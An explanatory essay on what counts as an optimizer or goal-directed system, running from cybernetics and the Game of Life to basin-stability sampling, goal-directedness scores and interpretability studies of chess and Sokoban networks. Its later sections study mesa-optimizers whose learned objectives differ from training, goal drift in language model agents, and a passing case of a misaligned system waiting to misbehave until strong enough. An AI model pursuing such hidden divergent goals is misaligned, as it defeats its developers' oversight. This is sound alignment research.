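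Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classified behaviour by what an object does rather than by its internal structure. They called behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy, and purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful by this definition, but a roulette wheel is not. Neither is a clock, because its movement is orderly but has no final condition. They admitted that the definition was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but considered the concept too useful to abandon.

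The requirement for an internal source of energy would probably exclude Flint's ball, since a thrown object is one of their examples of passive behaviour. But they also classify a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the energy comes from the air even though the bird is steering. For the same reason, the requirement might exclude an AI that achieved its goals only by persuading people to act, which seems worse than failing to exclude the ball.

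A more useful distinction is whether signals from the goal guide the behaviour throughout. A frog's strike at a fly is too fast for the frog to correct. Rosenblueth and colleagues still call it purposeful, but reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour under continuing feedback. Wentworth's algebraic solver also works without such feedback. Flint could call it an optimizer without feedback and keep "optimizing system" for the torpedo, but he would need another test to identify the solver as an optimizer, since it doesn't recover from disturbances.

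### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) offers such a test, which he called directive correlation. It checks whether an action matches its circumstances across a range of possible cases.

Suppose an aircraft can take any of eight courses. Its course determines where it will be when a shell arrives and, through the gun's tracking equipment, where the gun points. The gun's aim and the aircraft's later position are directively correlated if the shell would hit on any of the eight courses, but would miss if the gun were aimed for a different course. This doesn't require correcting the shell in flight. A gun that could hit the aircraft on any of 80 courses would show a greater degree of directive correlation.

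The algebraic solver would pass this test, because its answer changes with the problem in the way needed to reach the minimum. The test also fits Kosoy's idea that an agent must succeed in many possible worlds. But it admits systems that Flint wanted to leave out. It counts a pocket calculator as goal-directed, along with a face-recognition network, which changes the name it gives to match the person in each photograph.

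### The ball in the bowl

Philosophers traditionally recognized goal-directed behaviour by plasticity, the ability to reach a goal from different starting points or by different routes, and persistence, the ability to make up for disturbances. These are close to Flint's basin of attraction and robustness. A ball in a bowl has both, since it returns to the bottom from any side, but few people would say it has a goal. Flint counts the ball as a weak optimizing system, while these philosophers treated it as a counterexample to defining goal-directedness by these two signs.

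The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed a way to exclude a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and returned to the subject in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (1977). He required the variables that control the process to be independent, meaning that the laws of nature allow them to take any combination of values at a given moment. The temperature of a heated room and the state of its heater meet this condition, since the room can be cold while the heater is off and only the thermostat connects the two. The ball fails it because its distance from the bottom of the bowl determines the force pulling it back, so one cannot change without the other.

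This would remove many of the awkward cases from Flint's definition. Gravity determines the pull of a black hole just as it determines the force on the ball, so the galaxy would no longer qualify. The gradient descent program would still qualify, because the computer's memory can hold any combination of estimate and slope until the code recalculates the slope.

However, the result depends on how we describe the system. If we describe the metal bar by the temperatures of its two ends, the variables are independent, since either end can have any temperature. If we describe it by the temperature difference and the heat flow, they aren't, because the difference determines the flow. Even in the thermostat, the temperature determines whether the heater is on, given the wiring, just as the ball's position determines the force on it, given the shape of the bowl. Nagel therefore has to distinguish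 between what follows from the laws of nature and what follows from how a particular device is built.

Nagel knew that such classifications might depend on the observer. In his 1977 lectures, which Suppes quotes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, he recalled that before Newton people regarded even falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. He left open whether the distinction always has an objective basis, but thought it most reasonable to look for one in the properties of systems.

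Independence is probably the most helpful of these additions for Flint's definition, since it excludes the ball and the black hole but keeps the thermostat. But it requires an observer to choose the controlling variables and say what connects them, which partly reintroduces the division into agent and environment.

### Goals that are never reached

Some behaviour seems directed at a goal but never achieves it. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers toward a moving light and overshoots. It then turns back even more strongly and overshoots further in the other direction, until it misses the light altogether. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more while lifting a glass of water to the mouth, spilling the water.

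Flint's definition can't distinguish such a failed attempt from no attempt, because neither system converges. One remedy is to consider what the system would do in easier conditions. For example, the machine might reach a light that moved more slowly. But the result then depends on which conditions the observer thinks are relevant, and the remedy doesn't help when the goal is impossible.

Taylor observed in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that the suggestions in the 1943 essay had come to seem more significant than they did at first. Impossible goals are a serious problem for those suggestions, because someone can search for treasure that doesn't exist but can't reach a definite relation to it. In Flint's terms, an inventor trying to build a perpetual motion machine has an empty target set, since no possible state of the world contains such a machine.

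Flint's wording requires only a tendency toward the target, so, as the Johns Hopkins researcher noticed, the system doesn't have to reach it. But another commenter pointed out that "toward" then needs a measure of how close each state is to the target. If such a measure ranks every state, a target set may be unnecessary. One could define an optimizing system as one that keeps moving up a preference ordering despite disturbances. This would cover the inventor, whose machines might waste less and less energy, someone who wants to travel as fast as possible, and Flint's example of a person making money, whose bank balance has no upper limit.

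Flint worried that every system moves up some ordering. The commenter offered a counterexample of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone takes the rock out, nothing else happens, so the system doesn't move up any ordering. Flint agreed and became more optimistic about using orderings, but he was still troubled by the entropy ordering, which every closed system moves up. He wanted a measure of how tightly an ordering constrains a system, one that would give the entropy ordering a score close to zero, and asked whether anyone knew of one.

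Yudkowsky's formula might distinguish optimizers from other systems that converge. If the baseline treats all microscopic states as equally likely, almost all of them have nearly maximum entropy, so a system that reaches such a state scores almost zero bits. An observer could combine Flint's test with Yudkowsky's measure by disturbing a system many times and averaging its scores, but this would require a baseline, which Flint's definition does not need.

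## Tests of convergence and goal-directed behaviour, from cellular automata to trained agents

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar tried to give exact definitions of the basins, disturbances and target sets that Flint had described in words. They worked in the Game of Life because it is simple enough to describe completely. It is an infinite grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

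Everything in this world consists of cells, so nothing in its rules separates an agent from its surroundings. Krakovna and Kumar call any state of the whole grid a pattern. An agent is a pattern with finitely many live cells, and a context is a pattern that serves as the agent's surroundings. To put an agent into a context, they overwrite part of the context with the agent's live cells and a border of dead cells, and the rules then determine every later state of the grid.

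### Robustness and retargetability in the Game of Life

A target is a set of patterns, and a run achieves it if the grid ever enters that set. The definitions are as follows:

- *Robustness.* An agent is robust for a target within a set of contexts if it achieves the target from every one of them.
- *Basin of attraction.* The basin is the largest set of contexts within which the agent is robust for the target.
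- *Retargetability.* An agent is retargetable for a collection of targets if, for each one, a small change to the agent produces a pattern that is robust for it. The same set of contexts has to work for all the targets.

Krakovna and Kumar keep Flint's definition of an optimizing system and give no separate formula for it. They add that an agent seems more like an optimizing system the more contexts it can handle and the smaller its target is. They consider several ways to measure the size of the set of contexts and of the target, such as counting patterns, counting live cells or using Kolmogorov complexity, but don't settle on one.

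A glider gun illustrates retargetability. It keeps producing gliders, five-cell shapes that travel diagonally across the grid. Rotating the gun sends the gliders into a different quarter of the board, so the gun is retargetable for four targets, each requiring a glider in a particular quarter. Krakovna and Kumar suspect that retargetability and robustness conflict, because if a small deliberate change can redirect an agent, a stray collision might too. Flint's robot has the same weakness because its sign can be flipped.

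In this framework, all disturbances have to be on the board from the start. To hit an agent after 100 steps, for example, one chooses a context with a glider that will reach it at that time. Flint also had in mind someone intervening from outside, and one of the framework's authors agreed in a comment that some outside disturbances probably have no equivalent on the board.

Achieving a target, as defined, is also weaker than converging to it. A blinker, a row of three live cells that alternates between horizontal and vertical, achieves the target "horizontal" even though it leaves one step later. Krakovna and Kumar offer a stricter definition that requires the run to stay in the target from some point on.

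### The verdicts and the empty board

They compare four patterns with Flint's examples:

| Pattern | Behaviour | Flint's counterpart | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | A two-by-two square that never changes | Bottle cap | No |
| Glider | Travels diagonally, and doesn't return to its path after a collision | Satellite | No |
| Eater | Destroys certain gliders and regains its own shape | Ball in a valley | Yes |
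| Mobile eater (hypothetical) | Would move around and consume other patterns | Ball with a robot | Yes |

For the eater, the target is a board that contains only the eater, and the basin includes boards with a glider heading toward the eater. A reader pointed out that the glider has to arrive along a particular diagonal, and perhaps at a particular stage of its four-step cycle.

The post originally counted the empty board as an optimizing system too. A lone live cell added to an empty board dies at the next step, leaving the board empty again. One author described the basin as all boards without a group of more than three live cells, which is slightly too broad because a blinker has only three cells and never dies.

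Krakovna and Kumar then realized that this reasoning applies to every finite pattern. A lone cell placed far from a block also dies, leaving only the block again. If recovering from such additions made the empty board an optimizing system, the block and every other finite pattern would be optimizing systems too. They called this result "not very interesting" and changed the post.

The change removed an awkward example, but the definition still needs a rule for which disturbances count. If any one of the block's four cells is deleted, the other three restore it at the next step. But adding a live cell that shares an edge with the block makes the whole group vanish within four steps. The block therefore counts as an optimizing system if the disturbances are limited to single deletions, but not if they include additions like this one.

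Another commenter accepted calling every finite pattern an optimizing system and proposed separating systems that don't affect each other. On this view, two distant planets falling toward each other form one optimizing system and the people on Earth belong to another, because neither system can influence the other before the planets collide. This would separate the block from a lone cell far away, but not from a cell placed beside it.

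All of these verdicts come from reasoning about known patterns, and the post reports no simulations. A computer could easily settle the question about the eater by sending a glider at it along each of 20 neighbouring diagonals, at each of the four stages of the glider's cycle, and counting how many of the 80 runs end with the eater alone. A reader familiar with the game expected most patterns to do badly on tests like this, since almost any change makes them collapse into debris. The reader also said it was an open problem whether any pattern could recover from a change to any single cell.

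### Measuring a basin by sampling

Physicists had already developed this kind of count for other systems. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, introduced basin stability, the probability that a system returns to a given state after a random disturbance, which may be large. To estimate it, one starts a simulation from T random points in a chosen region and counts the M runs that return to the desired state. The estimate is M/T, and its standard error is

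standard error = √(S(1 − S)/T)

where S is the true basin stability. The error is largest when S is one half. With 500 runs it is always below 0.023. Getting it below 0.01 takes about 2,500 runs, and getting it below 0.001 takes about 250,000.

Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016) point out in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* that the number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many variables the system has. The method measures only the basin's share of the region, not its shape. A very small basin needs more runs because most of them miss it. If 1% of disturbances lead back to the desired state, it takes about 10,000 runs to get a standard error of a tenth of that value.

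Researchers also have to choose the region carefully, because the same program can have a very different basin stability in a different region. Flint's square-root program reaches √2 or −√2 from almost any starting estimate between about −22.4 and 22.4. Its basin stability is about 75% if the starting estimates are spread evenly between −30 and 30, but about 22% if they are spread evenly between −100 and 100.

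Menck and colleagues used a simple model of the Amazon rainforest to show what measuring the size of a basin adds to the usual tests of stability. Above a critical level of forest cover, the forest grows toward a stable level, and below it all the trees die. A drier climate raises the critical level. Suppose the stable level is 80% cover and disturbances can leave the forest at any cover from 0 to 100% with equal probability. The forest recovers from 80% of disturbances if the critical level is 20%, but from only 40% if the critical level is 60%. In both cases it recovers from a very small loss at the same speed, so a test that uses only small disturbances would find no difference.

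Menck and colleagues' main application was to networks whose parts have to stay in step, such as the generators in a power grid. They simulated networks of at least 100 identical oscillators and found that regular networks recovered from large disturbances more often than random ones, although tests based on small disturbances had favoured random networks. Real power grids are mostly somewhere in between, and they conjectured that this is a compromise between the two kinds of stability. They compared only the layout of the connections in real grids, so they did not measure how often an actual grid recovers.

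Later researchers simulated power grids more directly. In *On structural and dynamical factors determining the integrated basin instability* (2019), the researchers disturbed one node at a time, changing its frequency and its position in the alternating-current cycle, and checked whether the whole grid synchronized again. They tried 500 random disturbances of each node at each connection strength. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016) reports 200 runs for each of 5,000 nodes, a million in all. If the grid recovers in all 200 runs for a node, the formula above gives an error of zero, which is clearly too low, so the researchers used a corrected estimate.

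Some basins have such intricate boundaries that tiny rounding errors change where a run ends. Schultz and colleagues simulated a driven pendulum with such basins at different levels of numerical precision. Individual runs sometimes ended in different states, but the estimated basin stabilities hardly changed. The estimation method failed for a mathematical system in which every part of one basin has pieces of the others arbitrarily close by. For that system, the estimates varied by up to 50% depending on the precision. Schultz and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation at lower precision and checking whether the result changes by more than the sampling error.

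AI systems often behave randomly, so the same starting point may lead to different results. *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* (2018) extends basin stability to random systems, with the same formula for the error. It also shows that a single set of runs can be used to test several targets, which would be useful for a trained model whose target nobody knows.

In these studies the researchers choose the target, such as a synchronized grid, and disturb the system with a single sudden change of state. This nearly tests Flint's definition, but it doesn't cover repeated disturbances or changes to the system's rules. Basin stability also doesn't account for the size of the target, so a target that included every possible state would have a basin stability of 100%.

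### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, addressed whether it is useful to describe a system as having a goal, which basin stability can't be used to determine. Their method is much like Yudkowsky's message-length test. They drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people treat a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps them predict what it does. Treating a falling stone this way doesn't help, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola.

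In their framework, a device is a rule that links inputs directly to outputs, and an agent is a goal combined with a way of choosing actions that serve it. An observer who initially considers the two equally likely can apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G is the average probability of the observed behaviour under the possible agents, and D is the average under the possible devices. Each average is weighted by how plausible the agents or devices were before the behaviour was observed.

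They tried this in a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and what was directly in front of it. This gives 24 situations with four possible responses each, so there are about 10¹⁴ different devices. An agent's goal was to reach one of the four balloons, and it usually took a shortest route but made mistakes at some unknown rate. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of D and G for six paths, so a lower figure means a better explanation.

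| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for magenta, then goes to green | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, at 92% |

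The roundabout route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. It still favours the agent explanation by about 98,000 to 1, compared with about 940 to 1 for the direct route to the magenta balloon. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the wasted steps.

Two of the verdicts depend heavily on which explanations the observer considers. The path that changes direction is attributed to an agent only if the observer allows for agents that switch goals. Otherwise, the agent figure rises to 92.1 and the device explanation fits better. For the random path, both explanations do worse than giving each of the four directions a one-in-four chance, which would score 138.6, so the 92% for "device" means only that it fit less badly than "agent".

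A more general difficulty is that a program for a device can itself contain a planner and a goal. If the observer considers every possible program and favours short ones, describing an agent as a device adds only the length of the planner to the description, however long the agent is observed. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing programs that take a long time to run. Because this penalty wouldn't count the time agents spend planning, nearly everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a larger penalty on complicated goals.

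Their method can also classify a neural network differently than the internal-search definition does. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves does not search ahead, but they consider it better described as an agent than as a device. Describing it as a device would require a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. But they did not calculate this, and they set the paths in the grid world by hand, so they did not try the method on a trained agent.

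They also did not disturb anything, so each verdict comes from one uninterrupted path, with the four balloons as the only possible targets. One could combine the method with Flint's by moving the agent to a random square partway through. If the agent then went straight to the magenta balloon, that would be further evidence of a goal, while a wall-follower would presumably follow the nearest wall.

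### Goal-directedness as prediction

MacDermott and colleagues also started from Dennett's idea, but in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* they produced a continuous score instead of a choice between two categories. The score is

goal-directedness = average total of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1/number of possible actions)]

where the total covers all of a system's decisions and the predictions come from the best model of something pursuing the goal. The candidate models range from the least competent to the most competent. For a single decision, they give each action a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β measures how strongly better actions are favoured. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain.

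This β is close to what one commenter on mattmacdermott's post had hoped to infer from a system's behaviour. To find it, one tries different values and keeps the one that best predicts what the system does. Doubling all the utilities halves the best β, so the score doesn't depend on their units.

Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is to its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best model also predicts an 80% chance, which gives an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. In this simple case, the score equals the KL divergence of the mouse's choices from random ones.

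They tested the measure on a grid of four rows and ten columns, with a cliff along the top edge and a goal in the top right corner. On each move, wind has a 30% chance of blowing the agent one square further up. The agent gets 10 points at the goal, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else. They calculated goal-directedness both for these rewards and for the best-fitting utility function that a small neural network could find.

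| Policy | Score for the actual rewards | Score for the best-fitting utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Reaching a larger goal is easier, so it is generally weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing that goal. This resembles Flint's requirement that the target be small compared with the basin. The other column stays high because the optimal policy moves toward the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy's moves better. With one goal square, the neural network did worse than the actual rewards, which is possible because its search doesn't always find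 the best function.

Adding a few random moves has a surprisingly large effect. A policy that moves at random only 10% of the time scores 2.4 for the actual rewards but 26.1 for some other utility function. One likely reason is that the models make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas an agent moving at random is as likely to step onto the cliff as anywhere else. Researchers who had to infer this agent's goal from its behaviour might conclude that it had a different goal.

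The method can sometimes detect long-term goals early. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it is at least as goal-directed toward the earlier outcome as toward the later one. For example, if an agent's choices today can affect next week only through tomorrow's state of the world, its pursuit of a goal for next week will also show up as goal-directedness toward tomorrow's state.

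The choice of outcomes to measure still matters. Any system that never acts at random is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions if the observer allows complicated enough utility functions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. Scores can also differ greatly between two almost identical policies if an early choice takes them to different parts of the environment.

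The wind makes this experiment a little closer to a test of Flint's definition than the balloon experiment. But the wind is a normal part of the environment, and MacDermott and colleagues didn't vary it or check separately how well the agent recovered from it. They suggest that changing the environment might help distinguish real goals from ones that merely fit the usual behaviour, but leave this for later work. The policies they tested were optimal solutions with varying amounts of randomness, rather than trained networks.

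### Tests on language model agents

Researchers can give a language model agent a goal in its instructions and see whether it achieves that goal. If it fails, however, it may simply lack the necessary skills.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures goal-directedness by how fully a model uses its capabilities towards a goal. In an invented example, a model's results on separate subtasks imply that it could complete 90% of a larger task, but it completes only 60%. The shortfall suggests that it isn't using its full abilities for the goal. A weaker model that completes 60% of the task, the most it can manage, would be more goal-directed despite achieving the same result.

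The researchers tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Those models are well over a year old, so newer ones may differ. The study tested how much of their ability the models applied to a goal, not whether they would still reach it after a disturbance. A model could use all its abilities in normal conditions and still fail when something unexpected happened.

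*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) first tests a language model agent's capabilities, then alters its environment in controlled ways and gives it tasks with more than one goal. The agent's behaviour was robust to changes that didn't make the task harder (mirroring a map would be one such change). It also coped with instrumental goals, which are intermediate steps toward the main goal. It did worse on harder tasks, and goal-like features irrelevant to the task affected its behaviour. The paper also looks for information about the goal in the model's internal activations, which purely behavioural tests don't examine.

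Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing Flint's definition on a trained model. The target is the assigned goal, and the altered environments show that the agent can reach it from various starting conditions. The misleading features are perhaps more revealing, because they show that some disturbances affect the agent without making the goal harder to reach. But a new environment mainly tests how wide the basin is. Testing recovery would also require interfering while the agent is working, for example by undoing one of its steps.

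A related concern is goal drift, in which an agent begins with its assigned goal but gradually starts pursuing something else. In Flint's terms, the system leaves the basin of the original target, or perhaps never had a basin that lasted the whole run. One could measure this by giving an agent a long task, inserting a distraction at a random point and counting how often it still achieves the goal. With 500 runs at each of ten task lengths, the standard error of the success rate at each length would be below 0.023. Runs without a distraction would show how much drift happens anyway.

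No published study appears to have classified a trained model by Flint's own definition, though methods for doing so exist, at least for simple agents. For example, a researcher could train a network to find the exit of a maze, move it to a random square at a random time in each of 500 runs, and count how often it still gets out. Repeating the test with an untrained network would show how often random movement succeeds. The researcher could then make small random changes to the trained network's weights, since Flint's definition covers changes to the machine as well as to its surroundings. The agent might recover from almost every move within the maze but from very few changes to its weights, and Flint gives no rule for combining the two results into one verdict.

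## Looking for search inside trained networks

A researcher can test a trained network for robust convergence by disturbing it and watching where it ends up, but to test for internal search, they have to look inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possibilities such as outputs, policies, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that meets this definition. Its objective is called the mesa-objective, and the one its developers trained it on is called the base objective.

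### Why the definition is about structure

Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioural objective as the objective an ideal observer would infer from its behaviour. Hanson's point about preferences implies that even a brick has a behavioural objective, so having one doesn't make a system an optimizer.

Researchers care about the objective inside a model because knowing it should let them predict what the model will do in new circumstances. Suppose developers reward a model for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in the training mazes is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" produce the same behaviour, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the model in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a model with the second objective would navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. Someone who could read the model's objective could predict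 this.

The definition is hard to apply. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition and that people have limited ability to interpret neural networks, so it would be hard to judge whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer. They also assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but say in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one.

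### Selection, control and models without search

Demski objected in *Selection vs Control* that the definition covers selection, which tries many options, but not control, which has to steer along a single path. It excludes even a heat-seeking missile that predicts its target's position with a simple model and calculates its course from a formula. Such a missile has a model of the world and a represented objective, but it doesn't search.

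The boundary between selection and control is not sharp. If checking an option takes no computation, a search can check them all. As checking takes more computation, the search has to choose more carefully what to check, and if it can't check anything, it has to get the answer right the first time, as a controller does. A chess program uses selection inside a controller, and a clever search algorithm needs something like control to decide which option to examine next. Demski added that a misaligned controller without search would not explicitly plan to behave well until it was strong enough to misbehave.

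Matthew Barnett made a broader complaint in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow*. He doubted that the definition fits humans, who are the standard example of mesa-optimizers because evolution selected them for reproductive fitness and they pursue other things. A person making a decision usually considers three or four alternatives at most, after heuristics have ruled out the rest, and Barnett saw little reason to think that the brain compares those alternatives using an explicit objective.

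Barnett's other example was a small network trained on a game with chests and keys. It could learn to follow the wall until a key comes into view and then move toward it. This involves no real search, but in a new environment the network might keep collecting keys when its developers wanted something else. He preferred the term "malign generalization", which covers any system that behaves so badly in new conditions that its developers would rather it had failed completely.

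One commenter replied that the 2019 paper makes two claims, that trained agents are optimizers and that their goals can differ from the criterion training used to select them. The second could be true even if the first is false. Another commenter compared three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape, Bob plans his escape for an hour a day, and Carol never plans to escape but would walk out through an open door. Bob spends most of his time like Carol, but the security risk he poses is much closer to Alice's. By analogy, a model that searches only occasionally could be nearly as dangerous as one that always does.

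Barnett's follow-up, *Malign generalization without internal search*, describes a lunar lander that trains only with red landing pads. It learns simple rules, such as how hard to fire each thruster when the red area is to its left. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, it lands skilfully in the crater. Evan Hubinger replied that simple examples like this are possible, but that a system probably needs optimization to be capable enough to pose a serious risk. He said he was quite uncertain about this.

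Alignment writers also disagree about how often training produces search. The 2019 paper argues that a search program can be a compact substitute for a complicated policy, as with the single long maze. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* objects that search also uses computation and memory, and that a network with a fixed amount of both might do better to use them for a better policy. The post allows that training might still select for control.

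To show that a network meets the definition, researchers need evidence that it represents future states or actions, compares alternatives, and scores them by an objective. They often begin with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations and check whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly.

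### Look-ahead in a chess network

Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network that played chess well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies such a network, taken from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines the network with a hand-written tree search, but the paper examines the network alone, which processes a position once and proposes a move. The network has 109 million parameters and plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. Its training did involve search, though, because it learned from the results of searches that used an earlier network.

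The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. Each puzzle has one winning line, in which Leela makes the first move, the opponent makes the second and Leela makes the third.

Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered the best move. They then ran Leela on the original board but replaced the activations for one square with those from the changed board. Doing this in layer 10 for the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. When they excluded that square, the first move's landing square and the changed square, the largest reduction from any one square in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to cut 50% to about 37%.

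The researchers also found a component that often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting the single number that controls this connection to zero had an effect large enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Other components follow the ways that knights, bishops and rooks move. When the researchers blocked the ones that would trace the consequences of the third move, the effect was at least that large in 60% of the puzzles with longer winning lines. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of Leela.

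This is strong evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, at least in difficult positions. However, the researchers followed only one line of play in each puzzle. They did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they say one might call search, or whether it scores them. They call their finding "look-ahead" and mention mesa-optimization only as a risk that networks like Leela might help people study.

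*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found that probes could also read the opponent's moves from the network, even where replacing activations gave no conclusive evidence that the network used this information. This gap in the evidence matters because comparing lines of play requires considering the opponent's replies.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the analyses on puzzles that the network "forgets", to test whether look-ahead fails on them or works normally without affecting the final move. It concludes that learned priors override the look-ahead. If so, finding a search inside a network would not be enough to predict its behaviour. That weakens the case for defining optimizers by their structure, which assumes that the mesa-objective determines the behaviour.

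### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Two groups have studied a type of network called DRC, which learns the game by trial and reward and has no built-in model of how the game works. It is recurrent, meaning it carries memory from one step to the next. Hubinger and colleagues had expected recurrent networks to be more likely to become mesa-optimizers, because they have more time to complete a computation.

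Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and uses them to guide its actions. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether and in which direction the agent would push a box off it, and whether and from which direction the agent would step onto it. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the routes became more accurate. During training, good routes appeared at about the same time as the agent became able to solve more levels with extra thinking time.

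They then built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the agent's activations to mark the short route as one it would never use and to point it toward the long one. Depending on the layer they changed, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases. The same kind of change to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random changes of similar size worked in about 30% of cases for the agent and between 4% and 32% for a box. The routes in the activations therefore affect what the agent does.

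The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. In some examples, it first forms a direct route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. A process that repairs blocked routes without comparing alternatives could look the same. Bush and colleagues call this planning and compare it to a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. It reports strong evidence of a plan. A probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and changing the activations the probe read could redirect a box. The agent sometimes paced in circles before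 making an irreversible move, and its plan changed 60% faster during these cycles than at other times.

They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search. They could not find a representation of each plan's value, and the levels where extra thinking time helped most were not the ones where a standard search algorithm has to examine the most positions.

### The case for a mesa-optimizer

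*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same network by the same group, reached a different conclusion. It examined the network's connections directly instead of relying on probes. The network's memory has 96 channels, each storing a number for every square. The paper found that 59 of them hold pieces of routes. For instance, a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

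They could also describe how the network builds a route:

1. It starts short pieces of route at the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends them square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. When two routes lead in different directions from the same square, the one with the higher number suppresses the other.

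The last step compares alternatives, and the researchers tested it on a level with two equally good routes. Both routes were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when they made the route-extending connections 1.4 times as strong. They found similar mechanisms in four more networks they trained separately.

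Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the numbers also act as a score, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the agent takes the route with the higher number. The training reward included a penalty of 0.1 for each step, but the numbers don't measure a route's length. The agent tends to take short routes because they connect a box to its target sooner. They used this tendency to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They conclude that the network is an agentic mesa-optimizer and that its learned objective differs from the training reward in a harmless way.

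This is the best-supported claim that a trained network meets the 2019 definition, but the evidence that the network scores routes is weaker than the evidence that it represents and compares them. The network compares pieces of routes locally, and the researchers did not identify a separate score for each complete plan. Its preference for short routes also comes partly from the order in which things happen, not from a stored quantity. Whether that counts as an "explicitly represented" objective depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

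### Optimization algorithms in transformers

Von Oswald and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a very different task in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023). They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next item in sequences that follow a linear rule. They argue that the transformers learn to work out the rule by running an optimization algorithm on the items seen so far.

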